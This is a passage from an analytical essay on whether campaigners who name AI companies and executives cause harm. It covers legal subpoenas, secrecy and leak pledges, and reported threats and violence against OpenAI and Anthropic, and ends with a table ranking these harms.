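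AI companies disagree about whether describing their technology as dangerous helps their business. Some critics think Anthropic's more dramatic claims about risk rest on little evidence and serve mainly to tell a story about the company, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has instead presented AI as a gradual extension of familiar products. Both companies have attracted enormous sums of money.

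There is also a little evidence that opposition can put investors off. According to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026), analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that growing resistance to data centers, along with some canceled projects, was "sapping confidence" among investors. But local residents were mostly objecting to electricity bills and construction, and investors lose money on a canceled data center whatever anyone says about AI.

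What critics say about a developer probably matters more than whether they name it. "This company is about to build a godlike machine" could attract an investor, but "This company's safeguards failed for under $300", roughly what FAR.AI found for xAI and Google, is much less likely to. Such criticism may still send customers to a competitor, as the QuitGPT boycott did, so campaigners who fear every frontier developer need to make clear that their concern covers all of them.

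### Whether accused projects hide

A developer that expects to be attacked for its work might stop describing it. KAIST did this on a small scale in 2018, when it removed the news of its defense center from its website after researchers threatened a boycott. But developers are often secretive before anyone criticizes them. Google was already working on Project Maven through a subcontract that hid its role before any employee protested. Frontier developers also withhold a lot for commercial reasons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early results from future models months ahead.

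*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post, argued that fear of exposure could slow down a secret project. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", meaning AI whose goals don't include human welfare.) The post was written soon after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, out of concern that a military or intelligence agency would build AGI in secret. It proposed that AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe development by any available means, including telling the public.

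The main benefit would come from the fear of leaks rather than the leaks themselves. Managers who can't tell which of their staff might talk will restrict access to files and reject good candidates, which will slow everything down. After Snowden's leaks, for example, intelligence agencies began requiring two people to work together when opening sensitive files.

Several readers thought the pledge would backfire because an agency would hire people who hadn't signed it. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 of them worry about safety, and 200 of those sign. An agency that rejects every signer loses a fifth of its candidates, which may slow the project a little. But the share of candidates who worry about safety falls from 30% to 12.5%, which makes the project more reckless. One reader suggested that outsiders should instead promise money to anyone who suffers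 for exposing a dangerous project, which would encourage leaks without showing the agency whom to reject.

Another reader expected governments to respond to a leak by hiding the work better and speeding it up, since they would have lost part of their lead. Someone else doubted that managers had much to fear from leaks. About five million Americans held security clearances, and this reader guessed that only ten or twenty had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. The author replied that bureaucracies overreact to scandals, so even one leak would produce rules that slowed everyone down.

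Neither side had any evidence from an AI project, and both were discussing governments, which can hide a whole program. A company that sells its models can't hide that it exists, but it can hide what its newest model does or how badly a test went. So far, insiders who speak openly have been more visible than leakers. Axios reported that alarm had spread to both parties in Washington within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. This gives campaigners a reason to ask for whistleblower protections and compulsory reports along with any change in conduct, because otherwise a company could satisfy their demand by disclosing less.

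### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 are the clearest case of a developer pressuring its critics. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, the company sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute, the small policy group Encode, and the Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, who had warned campaigners not to punish companies for being candid.

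Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked about SB 53, the state's AI safety bill, which Encode supported. Johnston said the company had asked him to name everyone he had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

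Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that took his side. That was reasonable to ask some of the recipients, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that he funded them. Kwon's reply doesn't explain very well why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure.

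Responding to the demands took small organizations time and legal help, and Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project. But the demands also brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on "mission alignment", said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", possibly at a risk to his career. California passed SB 53 anyway. There is no sign that Calvin or Johnston stopped criticizing the company, though nobody knows how many people saw what happened to them and decided to keep quiet.

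Companies may also monitor their critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reports on Anthropic's plans to monitor its opponents. A company whose staff receive death threats has a legitimate reason to look for such threats, but monitoring activists in general could discourage peaceful ones.

### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED reported that an internal chat message warned of a man from Stop AI who had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Security staff told people to take off their badges when they left. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several offices and "murder people". He didn't carry out an attack, and he was still missing the following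 April.

The man had founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter, the hunger striker. According to Stop AI, he had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the companies' security teams. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI. Its leaders had refused to let the two founders break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and Holly Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out.

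It's hard to blame other people's naming for this threat, because the man had organized protests against OpenAI himself. He had also said he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced people in science and work. Still, months of protests outside the same offices had made OpenAI the group's usual target, and he had been to those offices before.

A more serious attack, in which nobody was hurt, followed on 10 April 2026. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses owned by Altman at 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a gate. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

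Police found a document on the suspect that advocated killing AI executives and listed the names and addresses of apparent executives, board members and investors. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis.

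Two days later, two people allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car, though it was unclear whether they were targeting him (Fortune, 2026). On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis and colleagues report that he left without violence and was not arrested.

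Not all such threats come from people who fear AI. In December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking out of frustration with the chatbot's answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

### Whether critics' words had a part in it

Moreno-Gama does seem to have feared extinction. Part of his document was about "our impending extinction", and PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there but had no role in the group and attended none of its events. In December 2025 he wrote on the server that "we are close to midnight" and that people should finally act. According to The Decoder (2026), a moderator replied that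 anyone who called for violence would be banned. He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the group said it would.

After the attack, Altman wrote that "words have power too" and mentioned an "incendiary" article about him from a few days before, a profile in the New Yorker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. But Moreno-Gama had written his words about midnight four months before the profile came out. The profile might have affected his timing, though there is no public evidence that he had read it.

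Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows anti-AI groups and is very critical of them, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment.

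Weiss-Blatt's argument applies to a generic warning as much as to naming, because someone who believes that AI is about to kill everyone doesn't need an activist to tell him who runs OpenAI. It also applies to what the developers themselves say. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that Altman and other AI chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. According to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), the industry's talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation too.

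OpenAI's own staff disagreed in public about how to respond. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

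Violence could raise AI risk as well as hurt people. In 2017 comments on Hoffman's essay, someone described a machine learning researcher who was less worried about superintelligence than about being murdered by people who feared it. Someone else replied that an arms race between frightened researchers would be much worse than an ordinary one, and pleaded with readers not to consider violence. An anonymous programmer working on AGI then said they had received death threats online, and that someone at a meetup had promised to hunt them down if their project became too capable. They said they had once been open to the argument about AI risk but no longer were. Another commenter asked for names and evidence, but the programmer refused for fear of attracting more attention, so nobody could check the story.

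Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering both their personal security and how they talk about their products. If they become less willing to admit the danger, the public loses some of the candor that Johnston wanted campaigners to protect. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a radical fringe can make moderate groups more credible, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement. Neither outcome is obvious yet. Hundreds of people marched on the AI companies three months after the firebombing, and more than 1,100 employees asked the government to help pace AI development the same month.

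### Why a person's name is more dangerous than a company's

A person is easier to attack than a company, which has guards, locked doors and lawyers, and can move a meeting or close an office for the day. Attackers can go to a person's home, where their family often lives too, which is why Altman published a photograph of his husband and child in the hope that it would discourage the next attacker. Condemning a person also suggests that the danger would end if that person were gone, even though the company would appoint somebody else.

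Naming only a company can still endanger its staff. Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters to kill whoever was there, and at five in the morning those people would most likely have been security guards. A campaign adds least to the danger when it names someone who is already famous and well protected, as Altman was. It could add a great deal to the danger faced by a junior engineer unknown to the public. Geoffrey Miller's proposal to stigmatize everyone who works for an AI company would therefore extend the risk to the people least able to pay for protection.

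Campaigners can reduce this danger without giving up criticism. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. It rejects signs with words or images, such as blood, that someone could take for a threat. PauseAI also argues that a peaceful movement gives frightened people an alternative to acting alone. That is plausible, but the group is defending itself, and nobody has tested the claim. Both groups' moderators responded properly to Moreno-Gama, but he allegedly went ahead anyway.

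### Ranking the harms

The table puts first the harms with the best evidence that public naming contributed.

| Harm | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that naming contributed | Can campaign design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal retaliation | Strong | Fairly strong, because OpenAI asked critics about their criticism | Only partly, by keeping good records, disclosing donors and arranging insurance early |
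| Threats and violence | Strong | Weak to moderate, because fear of extinction may have been enough | Partly, by targeting decisions, leaving out private individuals and excluding threatening language |
| More secrecy | One small case at KAIST | Good for that case, very weak for frontier developers | Largely, by demanding disclosure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Free publicity | Testimony and anecdotes | Weak, and mostly about general talk of AGI | Largely, by criticizing carelessness without advertising power |
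| A new rival | Strong | Very weak, because the fear of DeepMind spread in private | Partly, by asking for rules that bind every developer |

Ranking them by how much they could add to the risk of catastrophe would almost reverse the order. A new frontier developer can speed up the whole field, while a subpoena mostly hurts the people who receive it. Violence belongs near the top of either list, since it can kill someone even if it never affects how anybody builds AI. Campaigners have the least excuse for ignoring the risk of violence, because they lose almost nothing by leaving out a junior employee's name.
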